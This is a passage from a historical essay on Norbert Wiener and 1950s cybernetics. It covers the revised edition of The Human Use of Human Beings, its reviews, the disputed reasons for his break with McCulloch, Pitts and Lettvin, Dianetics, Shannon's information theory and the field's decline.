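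Other cuts had little to do with politics. The first edition had a longer history of inventions, and it also discussed medical progress, possible carcinogens in synthetic food, and America's dependence on foreign oil, copper and tin. Heims calls these passages digressions. He thought the second edition tidier but missed the bluntness of the first.

Wiener also added descriptions of new machines by the British researchers Ross Ashby and Grey Walter, and an account of two large meetings with business managers he had attended since 1950. He wrote that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before, because many of the managers had understood the social dangers of automation. This is the clearest softening of a warning about machines, but he kept the comparison with slave labor and the attack on industrialists who leave the public to pay for the damage.

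Some people have said that Wiener revised the book under pressure, and the timing makes this plausible. In 1954 the government held the hearings that branded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the atomic bomb laboratory, a security risk. Heims writes that in such an atmosphere it would not be surprising if a publisher preferred a less political book. But he infers this from the climate of the time, and cites no letter, editor or witness to show that anyone pressured Wiener. He also offers a more ordinary explanation, that Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India, his autobiography and several research projects, and took little interest in revising an old book, although he must have approved the changes.

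There is no evidence, then, that anyone forced the revision. The 1954 text contains passages that a nervous publisher would have had good reason to remove. Wiener still complained that it was becoming "more and more perilous" for Americans to question the doctrine that a thing is worth its market price.

### What the first reviewers objected to

The early reviews were mostly friendly. Kirkus, an American book-trade review service, covered the book on 1 August 1950, before publication. The reviewer called it profound and full of warnings, and said that Wiener feared people might create a Frankenstein, but complained that readers without scientific training would not fully understand a book meant for them.

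Hunter Mead, a professor of philosophy and psychology at the California Institute of Technology, wrote the longest assessment by an academic, in the February 1951 issue of Caltech's *Engineering and Science*. He classed about a third of the book as applied cybernetics and another third as the social implications of modern technology in general. The rest, he wrote, was hardly more than "Wiener's social and political views". Mead was partly complaining about the book's organization, since Wiener could jump from Parkinson's disease to a comparison of the Catholic Church with the Communist Party. He was also separating Wiener's science from his opinions, and a less friendly reader could have used that separation to dismiss the opinions.

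Mead wrote that Wiener, unlike many scientists who range outside their field, seldom seemed naive or dogmatic. Another review in the same column was much less generous to William Laurence, a science reporter for The New York Times who had written a book on the hydrogen bomb. The reviewer complained that few fully informed scientists would agree with Laurence's conclusions and that ordinary readers would not know this. Reviewers may have been more patient with Wiener because of his standing as a scientist, though the two books made different claims and may have had different reviewers.

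Newspapers were interested in the drama of Wiener's warnings. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle of 18 August 1950 began its story with the line "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will" and introduced Wiener as a bearded former boy prodigy. This opening told readers more about his appearance than about his reasons. Wiener did connect the two threats. He thought a war with Russia would speed up automation, and he estimated in the book that a major war would put the automatic age in full swing in less than five years.

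Objections to the substance of Wiener's warnings came from industry. Time reported that people had often "pooh-poohed" him as an alarmist before he spoke at the Manhattan dinner for managers, but it did not say who they were. At the dinner, a vice president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer and had an obvious interest in the matter, said that society had always accepted new tools gradually and that sudden change had never happened. He had just described how UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, without saying how many clerks it would replace.

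Luther Gulick, the respected president of the Institute of Public Administration, agreed with Wiener and made much the same prediction with more exact figures. He calculated that the new machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, and he expected about 7.5 million people to lose their jobs to them within ten years.

British readers don't seem to have objected to Wiener's politics either. The journal *Philosophy* published a review in 1952. When the revised edition reached Britain, The Spectator's *Recent Reprints* (1955) recalled that British critics had received the original with respect and enthusiasm, though it had fewer readers there than in the United States. It credited the book with "almost scriptural influence" among American intellectuals and called its outlook humane and unorthodox.

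These reviewers complained about difficulty and digression and raised a few doubts about the speed of automation, but they hardly questioned Wiener's right to speak. The sample is small, however, and none of the named reviewers was a mathematician or a computer engineer. Scientists who thought poorly of the book may not have reviewed it.

### Was Wiener already a popularizer?

Kirkus noted that *The Human Use of Human Beings* came from a general publisher and was for the layman, and Mead called it the "inevitable" popular sequel to *Cybernetics*. Wiener also called it a "small popular companion" to *Cybernetics* in the preface to that book's second edition.

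Wiener was known for public warnings before *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared in 1950, though the book brought them a larger audience. In December 1948, Time's *In Man's Image* described him stopping "in a cold sweat" throughout *Cybernetics* to look a few years ahead, and quoted his prediction that machines would devalue the human brain.

He had not given up research for it, either. The book describes a device he worked on at MIT with the engineer Jerome Wiesner to let deaf people receive speech through the skin. It split speech into frequency bands and sent them as vibrations to different places, such as the thumb and fingers of one hand. In a test with a vocabulary of twelve words, a user made only six errors in eighty random repetitions. Wiener also described a small three-wheeled cart that steered toward light and swung from side to side when its feedback was too strong, much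 as a patient's hand does in purpose tremor. The Army Medical Corps photographed the cart for teaching its neurologists, and Wiener apparently did not mind, although he refused to do military work.

The book gave colleagues a reason to call Wiener a popularizer, but there is little sign that they held it against him in the first few years. Mead, the one academic critic whose opinion is clear, admired the book's range. Heims gives a harsher account of what most scientists thought of Wiener, but he doesn't say when they held these opinions. He gives particular weight to Wiener's refusal to do military work, which Wiener had announced more than three years before the book came out.

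## The break with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin

Late in 1950, a few months after *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared, Wiener persuaded MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics to take on researchers who studied the nervous system. Lettvin (1998) recalled in his autobiographical chapter, *Jerome Lettvin*, that he, McCulloch and Wall moved from Illinois to MIT in 1951 to join Pitts. Soon after they arrived, Wiener cut off all contact with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin and never told them why.

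### The plan of 1951

Wiener and Jerome Wiesner, the engineer who had worked with him on the hearing device, sent the invitation at Pitts's urging. In *Warren and Walter*, an essay about his two friends, Lettvin wrote that Wiesner wanted a center for a science that did not yet exist. Lettvin and another friend, Oliver Selfridge, called this science experimental epistemology, the laboratory study of how a brain comes to know things.

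McCulloch gave up the most, leaving a full professorship of psychiatry at the University of Illinois to become a research associate at MIT, without a place on the faculty. According to Lettvin, he badly wanted to return to New England, but he resigned his chair to learn advanced mathematical methods from Wiener. Wall (2001) explained in the memoir *Patrick D. Wall* that he easily gave up a professorship in anatomy at the University of Chicago because the department had just dismissed Roger Sperry, who later won a Nobel Prize. Lettvin, who had been working nights at a state hospital with 8,000 patients and eight doctors, joked that he gave up nothing.

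By then Pitts was working on problems much closer to Wiener's mathematics. In their 1943 paper, he and McCulloch had treated each nerve cell as a logical unit that either fires or does not, so that a network of cells could compute whether a statement is true. After the war he turned to very large networks whose cells were connected at random in two or three dimensions. Lettvin, who admitted he had not understood this work at the time, reported its main result. Under a few loose conditions, a pattern of signals entering at one edge of the network produced a related pattern at another edge. Once the input stopped changing, the output settled into a signal with constant statistical properties.

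In 1951 Pitts proposed an experiment to apply this to a real brain. Lettvin would cut underneath a slab of an animal's cortex, severing its connections to the rest of the brain but leaving its blood supply intact. He would then stimulate one edge through many electrodes and record from the opposite edge. Pitts expected to measure how densely the cells were connected by comparing the strength of the input and output signals across different frequencies. Lettvin considered the surgery difficult and the computation "a nightmare", and the experiment does not seem to have gone ahead.

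In the *Oral History Interview with Patrick Wall* (Liebeskind, 2005), Wall said that MIT's mathematicians and electrical engineers had invited the group, and that the head of biology was rather hostile to it. Wall believed Wiener thought the experimenters were there to show that the details of cybernetics were true. If so, Wiener and the others expected different things, because Wall and Lettvin had spent the previous year looking for mistakes in accepted theories of the spinal cord.

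### The letter from Mexico City

Wiener ended the relationship by mail while he and his wife, Margaret, were staying at Rosenblueth's house in Mexico City. According to Lettvin, he sent Wiesner a registered letter severing all relations with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin forever. Later writers quote a telegram in which Wiener told Wiesner that "all connection between me and your projects is permanently abolished". Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, says instead that Wiener wrote an angry letter to the president of MIT. Lettvin's account is probably more reliable, because Wiesner protected him at the laboratory, whereas Dyson was summarizing a biography. Wiener may have written to both Wiesner and the president.

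Lettvin twice dated the break to 1952, but Dyson and Alexander Brown's review *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2006) both give 1951. Dyson adds that Wiener was fifty-seven, an age he reached on 26 November 1951. If Dyson is right about both the year and the age, the break came in the last five weeks of 1951. This fits Wall's memory that Wiener denounced McCulloch just as the group arrived. Wiener and McCulloch were still together at a congress in Paris in 1951, where they posed for a photograph that Husbands and Holland (2012) reproduce in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*. December 1951 is therefore the most likely date, and Lettvin, writing decades later, may have been wrong by only a few weeks.

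### The allegation about Wiener's daughter

The best-known explanation comes from *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), a biography of Wiener by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. They argue that Margaret Wiener caused the break by telling her husband that several young men in McCulloch's group had seduced the Wieners' daughter Barbara years earlier, when she was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. The biographers treat the accusation as false, and no known evidence supports it.

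They also suggest a motive. In Brown's summary, Margaret hated McCulloch for his drinking, liberal politics and freewheeling life, and she feared that his company would worsen Wiener's depression. Brown found the argument compelling. Barbara and her sister Peggy had given the biographers free access to the family's papers, and the biographers write that Margaret made similar baseless accusations against both daughters when they were young.

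But the evidence that Margaret told Wiener this story is thin. Dyson pointed out that it comes from a single informant, Rosenblueth, who described the conversation to Lettvin and others about ten years later, and remarked that such evidence would not convict anyone of murder. Rosenblueth died in 1970, long before the biography appeared. Dyson thought it unlikely but possible that Rosenblueth had made the story up for reasons of his own.

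Lettvin had hinted at the story before the biography appeared. In *Warren and Walter* he blamed a personal misunderstanding "that was manipulated by the Wiener family". In 1998 he wrote that Rosenblueth, Wiener's host in Mexico (misprinted in the book as "Rosenblith"), had told him years later what happened. He called it a shameful story in which Wiener was as much a victim as the others, and declined to repeat it. The biographers therefore did not invent the family explanation. But Lettvin was not a second witness, because he was repeating what Rosenblueth had told him. He also had an obvious interest in denying the accusation, since it was aimed at his group.

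Wall seems to have accepted the same explanation. He wrote that McCulloch's "very generosity and hospitality" had caused the denunciation, which makes sense if the trouble concerned a guest in McCulloch's house. But in the sentence before, he referred readers to Lettvin's chapter, so he may have had the story from Lettvin too.

Margaret Wiener died in 1989, before she could answer. She had not been on speaking terms with her daughters, the book's most important family sources. One of Wiener's nieces wrote to The New York Review of Books to thank Dyson for his doubts, and called the book's portrait of her aunt destructive. Ranulph Glanville, a cybernetician who admired the book, says in his review, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, that he had heard people disagree with its account of the break, but he does not give their objections.

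Even if Margaret did make the accusation, it does not fully explain what Wiener did. He ended several friendships and a major research project at once, and according to Dyson he did not try to find out whether the story was true. Dyson also describes violent mood swings throughout Wiener's life, with depressions lasting months. In that state, he might have believed an accusation he would otherwise have questioned. The family explanation is plausible and fits where he wrote the letter, but it is unproven.

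### Other possible reasons

Some accounts attribute a very different explanation to Wall. In this version, Wiener asked McCulloch for facts about the brain and built a theory on them. When he presented it at a congress, the physiologists there rejected it, and Wiener decided that McCulloch had set him up.

McCulloch's physiology was open to attack. He had traced connections in the brain by putting strychnine on nerve cells, which made them all fire at once and sent a wave along their fibers. He assumed that the wave broke up at the next set of cells, so any place where he could still detect it had to be directly connected to the poisoned spot. Wall found that the wave could pass through some junctions intact and that some cells never produced it. Another researcher showed that McCulloch had misread a different effect when he concluded that certain strips of cortex suppressed activity. Wall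 also enjoyed McCulloch's stories so much that he soon stopped trying to separate the fact in them from the fiction. Wiener, who was not a physiologist, could easily have repeated something that specialists knew to be wrong.

Still, in his 2001 memoir Wall gave McCulloch's hospitality as the cause, rather than any such humiliation. The story is also usually told without a date or the name of the congress, so it is hard to check. It deserves less weight than the family explanation, although both could be true, since Wiener would have been more ready to believe the worst if he already felt that McCulloch had made a fool of him.

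Wiener had an older grievance against Pitts, who had lost a manuscript Wiener was working on around 1947. Lettvin, who was then taking courses at MIT, decided to take the blame and left for Chicago about a month before the end of term. Since Wiener later helped bring Lettvin back to MIT, he had presumably forgiven them both by 1950.

Wiener's refusal to do military work does not explain the break either. Pitts had spent two years with the Kellex Corporation, which worked on the atomic bomb, and Wiener had visited him and Lettvin in New York during that time. Lettvin had equipped his hospital laboratory with $5,000 from the Office of Naval Research. At MIT, Wall remembered, puzzled admirals and generals came to see how their money was being spent. Wiener belonged to the same laboratory and had recommended the group to it, so he could not have been surprised by its funding a year later.

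### Pitts and McCulloch after the break

Lettvin believed that the break destroyed Pitts, who had run away from his father as a boy and had come to see Wiener as a father. Pitts burned everything he had written, including his work on random networks, so Lettvin's short description is one of the few records of what Pitts had found. Pitts withdrew from his friends and died in 1969, at forty-six, in a small rented room.

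Pitts's decline took years, however. Soon after the break, he designed a way to locate activity inside a cat's spinal cord. Wall and Lettvin recorded voltages at many points, and the group used the differences between neighboring points to calculate where current entered and left the cells. The arithmetic took almost a year by hand, and they published the results in 1955. In June 1954 *Fortune* included Pitts, along with Shannon, in a list of twenty outstanding scientists under forty. He then worked on smell for two or three years, and he co-wrote the famous 1959 paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", which showed that the frog's eye picks out features such as movement before it sends signals to the brain.

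Pitts also drank heavily and had struggled with depression for years. Some later accounts suggest that the frog experiments disappointed him because they left less for logic to explain. Lettvin, a trained psychiatrist who witnessed all this, still dated Pitts's decline from the break with Wiener.

The effect on McCulloch's research is less clear. Lettvin wrote that after 1952 McCulloch lost interest in continuous processes, the smoothly changing quantities that Wiener's mathematics handled best, and spent his time on new kinds of logic. The group's laboratory reports show the same interest. The first item in one of them, *Neurophysiology*, by McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues, is about probabilistic logic, an attempt to extend ordinary logic to uncertain outcomes. But Lettvin also wrote that McCulloch was bored with laboratory work by 1948 and had already begun to look for a new logic.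 In the break, McCulloch lost the teacher he had come to MIT for, which may have pushed him further in a direction he had already chosen.

The group survived. Wall wrote that everyone except Pitts carried on under Wiesner's protection, and he told Liebeskind that the discussions at MIT were excellent. The British researcher Alex Andrew visited in the mid-1950s and later described a "fruitful and colourful period" in *Reminiscences of McCulloch and Pitts and some others* (Andrew, 2004).

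### What Wiener lost

Dyson overstates the effect of the break when he writes that it ended Wiener's venture into biology and his hope of uniting it with cybernetics. Rosenblueth was still his friend, and another group at the Research Laboratory of Electronics, under Walter Rosenblith, also studied the nervous system. Wiener added a chapter on brain waves to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. But he lost the people he had chosen to test his ideas on living nerve cells, and with Pitts he lost a student he had expected to become one of the world's most important scientists.

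Losing Pitts affected Wiener's work on machines as well as on biology. One way to build a learning machine is to start with a network of random connections and let experience change them. Pitts had been working out the mathematics of random networks, and with him Wiener might have developed his own theory of learning machines. When Wiener wrote about learning machines in 1960, he relied on other people's programs.

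Brown reports that the biographers also claim the break doomed cybernetics as a unified field. Glanville found this too simple. He thought many cyberneticians had also neglected their subject, and he cited an argument that the field later suffered when the American government restricted military funding for research. McCulloch's group had never depended on Wiener's good will for money, since Wiesner continued to support it.

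Friendship with the group would have done little to improve Wiener's reputation among physiologists. When Wall presented its first spinal cord results at an international congress in Montreal, four of the most eminent men in the field called him into an office and told him that his results were surely an artifact and that he had fallen into bad company. One of them, John Eccles, later adopted the group's main idea as his own, according to Wall.

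### McCulloch's circle and the younger researchers

The break may have done more harm to Wiener's contact with younger people interested in thinking machines. Many of them gathered around McCulloch, including Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who became leading figures in artificial intelligence at MIT. Lettvin thought McCulloch's approach explained this. McCulloch wanted to understand the brain by building a model and comparing it with the real thing, and he would rather have failed at making a brain than succeeded in describing one more fully. Minsky recalls in the Web of Stories recording *Warren McCulloch* that he spent a lot of time with McCulloch, and sometimes traveled with him, around the time the artificial intelligence laboratory began. When McCulloch said that Minsky had a mind like a steel trap, Pitts agreed that it was "always clanging shut on nothing".

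McCulloch was also good at bringing people together. In September 1949 he gave the opening talk to the Ratio Club, a group of mostly young British scientists who met in London to discuss cybernetics. Husbands and Holland show that he later helped several of them with visits and collaborations. Turing joined right after the first meeting, and the mathematician I. J. Good joined a year later. Wiener had British contacts of his own, but after 1951 he could no longer expect to meet new people through McCulloch.

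Wiener's habits were another obstacle. He liked to think aloud and wandered around MIT looking for listeners, most of whom could hardly follow him. Dyson writes that busy people there respected his achievements but learned to keep out of his way. Young researchers at the institute could have sought him out despite the quarrel, but some may have had other reasons not to.

McCulloch probably would not have passed on Wiener's warnings even if they had remained friends. At a psychiatric meeting in London in 1949, the neuropsychiatrist F. L. Golla objected that living beings could "objectify themselves" and no machine ever could. McCulloch answered that machines already had ideas and purposes, and that it would not be hard to design one with reflective knowledge of its own thinking. That same year, Wiener wrote that every degree of independence in a machine was a degree of possible defiance. McCulloch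 thought a machine that understood itself would be interesting to build, and he did not raise the question of how people would control it.

Wall and Lettvin might have been more sympathetic to Wiener's politics. Wall had belonged to the Communist Party until the late 1940s and distrusted authority all his life, and Lettvin was the son of an anarchist. But there is no sign that they or Pitts shared Wiener's fear of machines, and neither Wall nor Lettvin connects the quarrel with it. Wiener's warnings had not discouraged any of them from working with him, either. He had published *The Human Use of Human Beings* before he invited them, and McCulloch still gave up a full professorship to join him.

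### Who knew about the quarrel

People who spent time at the laboratory knew that something had happened. Andrew, who was there only briefly, calls it an "unfortunate split". Fewer people knew the alleged reason. McCulloch never learned why Wiener had dropped him, Rosenblueth began to tell the story only around 1961, and the general public could not read it in detail until 2005. *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life*, Cornelia Dean's (2005) review of the biography for The New York Times, still introduced the break as a riddle.

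Reviewers of Wiener's books in the 1950s therefore could not have held the family story against him. A scientist at MIT could have known that he had abandoned his closest collaborators without explanation, and might have concluded that his judgment was unreliable on other subjects too. Such a scientist would clearly have been discounting his warnings because of his personal standing, but no critic is known to have cited the quarrel as a reason.

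McCulloch had more reason than most to belittle Wiener, but he did not do so in print. He began his later history of cybernetics with Wiener, saying that Wiener had written "elegantly" about control and communication as he saw the subject coming.

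## The cybernetics fad of the 1950s

Few people outside MIT knew that Wiener had broken with McCulloch, but many had already heard of cybernetics. Gittleson (1950), in *Sacred Cows in Collision*, a review essay for the American Scientist, called it "the big new idea of the times". Over the next ten years, people applied the word to psychiatry, management, politics and a therapy invented by a science fiction writer, and many scientists came to regard it as a fad. This mattered for Wiener's warnings because he had published them as part of cybernetics.

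### Newspapers, novels and films

Most journalists came to cybernetics through computers. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, the cover story of January 1950, described Wiener's book as an early sign of the intense speculation that the new calculators had set off. The article predicted that Harvard's latest machine would have "more effect on mankind than atomic energy", a forecast that the Computer History Museum calls too enthusiastic. It ended with a warning that people might specialize in serving machines while their brains grew smaller. Wiener worried more about who would own the machines and what the owners would use them for.

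*You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), a February article in The Saturday Evening Post, quoted prominent mathematicians and computer scientists who feared that thinking machines might go insane or help someone like Hitler or Stalin dominate the world. The men who built the machines told the magazine they did not share these fears. They expected computers to create hundreds of thousands of jobs.

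The New York Times and the Herald Tribune ran full-page reviews of *The Human Use of Human Beings* on 20 August 1950. The Times headline referred to a "machine-eye view" of human behavior, and the Herald Tribune's to an age of machines that think. Gittleson thought the headlines were good but misleading. As she understood the book, Wiener wanted machines to take over routine work so that people could do something better with their brains. But she thought he was partly responsible for the confusion, because he insisted on the parallel between brains and machines on one page and on the superiority of the brain on the next.

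The fad also reached France. Monoskop's *Information theory*, a bibliography with historical notes, describes a congress in Paris in January 1951 where 300 people heard 38 papers and saw 14 machines from six countries. The organizers invited Wiener and McCulloch, who were still friends, and Howard Aiken, who had quarreled with Wiener over the Harvard symposium. At least five French books on cybernetics or thinking machines followed between 1952 and 1955. In the United States, NBC's 1954 documentary *The Search* featured Wiener, Shannon and Forrester.

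Novels also drew on cybernetics, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo*, and advertisers promoted such fiction alongside Wiener's book, according to Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, a review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment*. Wiener wrote some science fiction himself, without much success, but he complained that his serious work had been "interpreted by a considerable public as science fiction and as sensationalism".

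American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* (1998) jokes that almost any author in the two decades after 1948 who wanted to sound deep put the word "cybernetics" in a title, and gives *Psycho-Cybernetics* and *The Cybernetic ESP Breakthrough* as examples. Stephan concludes from the evidence in Kline's book that foundations and government agencies looked very favorably on grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics.

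### Wiener and the social sciences

Wiener had told Bateson and Mead that social statistics covered periods too short for his methods. In *Cybernetics* he also objected that social scientists disturb what they study. An astronomer cannot affect a star by looking at it, but an economist who investigates the stock market is likely to upset it. Wiener thought that social research could therefore never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places, and he called some of his friends' hopes for the social uses of his book false.

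The same chapter, however, is full of social theory. Wiener took the idea of homeostasis, the feedback by which a body keeps its temperature steady, and applied it to communities. He argued that a small country town has a good deal of homeostasis because people who cheat their neighbors soon face public disapproval. A large society has much less, he thought, because the rich can protect themselves with privacy and libel law and own the newspapers and radio stations. He used game theory to attack the belief that free markets regulate themselves. With many players, he wrote, the usual result is a series of coalitions and betrayals that never settles.

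Swann reconciles the two positions by pointing out that Wiener objected to social scientists using the mathematics of cybernetics, but not its principles. This rule is consistent but was hard for others to apply, and a sociologist could easily have read the chapter as an invitation.

Wiener was also inconsistent in his letters. He told the political scientist Karl Deutsch that societies have more complex communications than machines but follow the "same grammar", and Deutsch cited the letter to support his own work on government. But in 1954 Wiener wrote bluntly to Herbert Simon and Charles Holt to dismiss their work in economics, as Auerbach reports in Issues in Science and Technology. Simon had tried seriously to use cybernetic ideas and later became a leading figure in symbolic AI. The sociologist Talcott Parsons and the British management theorist Stafford Beer also built on cybernetics,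 Beer with more success in Auerbach's opinion.

Wiener's desire for publicity made matters worse. He had decided after the war to warn the public about the dangers of automation. He needed popular books and interviews to do so, and he could not control how readers used the word "cybernetics".

### Dianetics

Wiener had a clearer reason to refuse when his name was used in connection with Dianetics. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine Astounding Science Fiction, had been an undergraduate at MIT, where he knew Wiener. In 1949 Campbell began working on Dianetics with one of his writers, L. Ron Hubbard, who later founded Scientology. In this therapy, patients relived painful memories, some supposedly from before birth.

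According to Nevala-Lee (2018), the cybernetics in Dianetics came from Campbell and arrived late. Hubbard named psychoanalysis, hypnosis and Christian Science as his main influences. Campbell, who had been to a lecture by McCulloch, told the writer Robert Heinlein that the brain was a computer of the same type as ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Two medical journals turned down a paper on the therapy for lack of evidence, and Campbell then published an article on it in his magazine. By the time Hubbard's book *Dianetics* came out in 1950, it was full of computer analogies. A successful patient became a "clear", like a cleared adding machine, and "demon circuits" drained the brain's resources. Wiener had described anxiety neuroses somewhat similarly in *Cybernetics*, as circular processes that used up the brain's capacity. Hubbard may never have read Wiener, whom he called "Dr.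 Werner" in a fake critique of Dianetics that he helped to write under the name of a nonexistent doctor.

Campbell wrote to Wiener that further study of Dianetics would be "of immense aid in your projects". Swann, citing Kline's book, reports that Wiener's lawyer demanded that the Dianetics Foundation stop using Wiener's name and take him off its list of associate members.

Shannon was much friendlier to Hubbard. He recommended him to McCulloch as one of the best science fiction writers and an interesting person to meet, "whether or not his treatment contains anything of value". McCulloch was traveling and did not meet Hubbard. The recommendation does not seem to have harmed Shannon's reputation, so contact with Dianetics was probably not enough to discredit a scientist whose work was secure.

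The book sold about 20,000 copies in its first two months, while *Cybernetics* had taken more than a year to sell 22,000. Gittleson treated Dianetics as a misuse of cybernetics and feared it would damage science's reputation, but she did not blame Wiener for it. She thought *The Human Use of Human Beings* went beyond the evidence in many places but called it honest, because Wiener admitted when he was speculating.

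Nevala-Lee regards the cybernetics in Dianetics as branding and says that Hubbard eventually removed nearly all of it. A conference paper, *Norbert Wiener, Cybernetics, and Scientology’s Foundational Doctrine* (2026), argues that popular postwar ideas about science played a larger part in what Hubbard taught from 1951.

### What Shannon could prove

Information theory attracted almost as much excitement as cybernetics, and many people did not distinguish the two. A seventeen-page bibliography of the field in September 1955 had both names in its title. But engineers still use information theory under that name, largely because of what Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

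Shannon measured information by how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives, and ignored what the message means. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in each outcome, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For a fair coin, both probabilities are ½ and H is exactly 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), which is about 0.137 + 0.332, or 0.469 bits. The receiver learns less from each toss because heads was likely anyway. A good code can record 1,000 tosses of the bent coin in about 469 binary digits on average, and no code can do better without losing some of the results.

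The same number applies to a noisy communication line. If a line randomly flips one binary digit in ten, the receiver is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each digit, so the line can carry at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per digit. Shannon proved that codes can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below this limit, but not above it. His proof did not provide practical codes, and engineers spent decades looking for them, but they could measure how far any real system fell short of the limit.

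Cybernetics had no general result of this kind. Saying that a brain, a factory and a market all used feedback did not predict anything that a measurement might contradict. Even Grey Walter, whose machines Wiener had described in his 1954 edition, complained that a cybernetic theorem had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one". In his *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch wrote that the members of the Macy conferences judged themselves guilty of "theoretical incompetence".

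Wiener had also proved important theorems. Shannon credited Wiener's wartime report on prediction with the first clear statement of communication as a statistical problem, and engineers came to call one of its results the Wiener filter. But they could use the filter without accepting his broader claims about animals and machines. Wiener's most exact work therefore did little for the reputation of cybernetics, which rested more and more on analogies.

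Wiener's book *Cybernetics* did not help his professional reputation. One biographer, quoted by American Heritage, found mathematical mistakes in it alongside "splendid but unrelated ideas". Wiener admitted in the 1961 second edition that the first contained many misprints and a few errors of content.

### Two editorials of 1956

Shannon worried about the excitement around his own theory. In December 1953 Fortune ran a long article on it by its technology editor, Francis Bello, who compared it with relativity and quantum theory. *TMI*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes how he had read a draft and asked Bello to acknowledge Wiener and to tone down the opening, since the theory was "not in the same league". Bello gave Wiener some credit but kept the comparison.

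Two years later Louis de Rosa, who chaired the information theory group of the Institute of Radio Engineers, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or concentrate on radio and wire communication. Shannon answered in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", an editorial of fewer than 600 words in the group's journal. He thought information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and that its popularity might collapse overnight when people found that a few exciting words did not solve their problems.

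Shannon believed that many concepts from information theory would prove useful to other scientists, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, the idea that a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder is a claim about people, so researchers have to test it under many conditions. He asked his own colleagues to publish less and do better research, because the subject had been "sold, if not oversold".

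Wiener replied in the same journal in June with *What is information theory?* (Wiener, 1956). He asked the field to return to "the general statistical concept of communication" from which it had begun. He thought engineers had come to treat one idea, the measure of information, as the only one that mattered. Monoskop describes this as a rejection of Shannon's narrower program.

Shannon and Wiener were both unhappy with how people were using information theory, but Shannon's advice was easier to follow, since an editor can turn down a weak paper. Wiener wanted researchers to understand several sciences at once, and he offered no test of whether they had succeeded.

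Engineers understandably preferred Shannon's approach. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, wrote that many who first discussed the theory had not really understood it and that most of the papers on it up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. The theorems survived this early confusion because engineers could go back to them.

### Kline's history of the decline

The fullest account of what happened to cybernetics is Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). Kline, a historian of engineering at Cornell, argues that the word became popular partly because it gave people a name for postwar technological changes that frightened them. He dates the decline of cybernetics in the United States to the late 1950s and the 1960s and gives several reasons. Science fiction had linked cybernetics with control from above, scientists increasingly considered it a fad, and even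 insiders such as Grey Walter and Mead doubted that it had succeeded as a quantitative science. Cybernetics also had a rival among computer scientists in artificial intelligence, a name that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose partly to separate their work from cybernetics. According to Auerbach, Kline also points to the deaths of the leading cyberneticians and to younger researchers' lack of sympathy for the field. The founding of the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, with the CIA's encouragement, did not reverse the decline.

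Swann includes Wiener's outsider position among the causes. It may have lost the field some contacts and money, but it cannot explain why cybernetic theorems so rarely predicted anything new. The founders' deaths are not a sufficient explanation either. Young engineers learned information theory in their basic training, so it did not depend on Shannon's personal influence. Cybernetics had no comparable body of results to teach, so it depended on a few exceptional people.

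Freeman Dyson offered a different explanation in The New York Review of Books. He thought that cybernetics had become a theory of analog processes, which vary continuously, just as digital computers were taking over, and that Shannon's digital theory was much easier to use. The first point is less convincing than the second, because the last part of Shannon's 1948 paper deals with continuous signals and Dyson himself says that Wiener had intended cybernetics to cover both analog and digital processes.

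Reviewers admired Kline's research but had objections. Benjamin Peters, a historian of Soviet computer networks, called the book the first authoritative history of American cybernetics. He doubted Kline's view that discussion of information is poorer now than in the 1950s, because Kline describes the older discussions in detail and the recent ones hardly at all. Swann regretted that the book, which focuses on the United States, mentions Stafford Beer, one of the most important figures in European cybernetics, only once. Auerbach thought Kline underestimated how common cybernetic ideas have become in machine learning and robotics, where researchers use them without calling them cybernetics, which would mean that part of the field's decline was only a change of name.

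### Did the fad hurt the warnings?

In the short run, the fad almost certainly spread Wiener's warnings. He had first published them in the introduction to a mathematical book, where few managers or newspaper readers would have found them without the excitement over cybernetics. But many people heard a cruder version, in which machines would think for themselves and take over.

Most of the early objections still addressed the merits of Wiener's claims. The computer builders in The Saturday Evening Post answered the fear of unemployment by predicting new jobs. Gittleson argued that machines could learn only in narrow ways and could not generalize or imagine. She disliked the publicity about mechanical brains but accepted the core of Wiener's economic warning. In a good society, she wrote, "no brain should be in competition, economic or other, with a machine".

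The fad probably did more harm later, when Wiener warned about learning machines in *Science* in 1960. By then many American scientists associated cybernetics with exaggerated claims, and they could easily have dismissed his warning as another one, even though a machine that learns can surprise its makers whether or not cybernetics is a successful science. Wiener himself saw a different problem. He wrote in the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* that his ideas had once seemed shocking, and that the main danger now was that readers would find them "trite and commonplace".

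## The FBI file and Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics

Wiener compared the FBI to the Soviet secret police in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and the FBI kept a file on him. Soviet journalists were then calling him a charlatan, but ten years later Moscow welcomed him as the founder of a science the Communist Party was about to adopt. Either the surveillance or the welcome could have given Americans a reason to distrust his warnings.

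### What is known about the file

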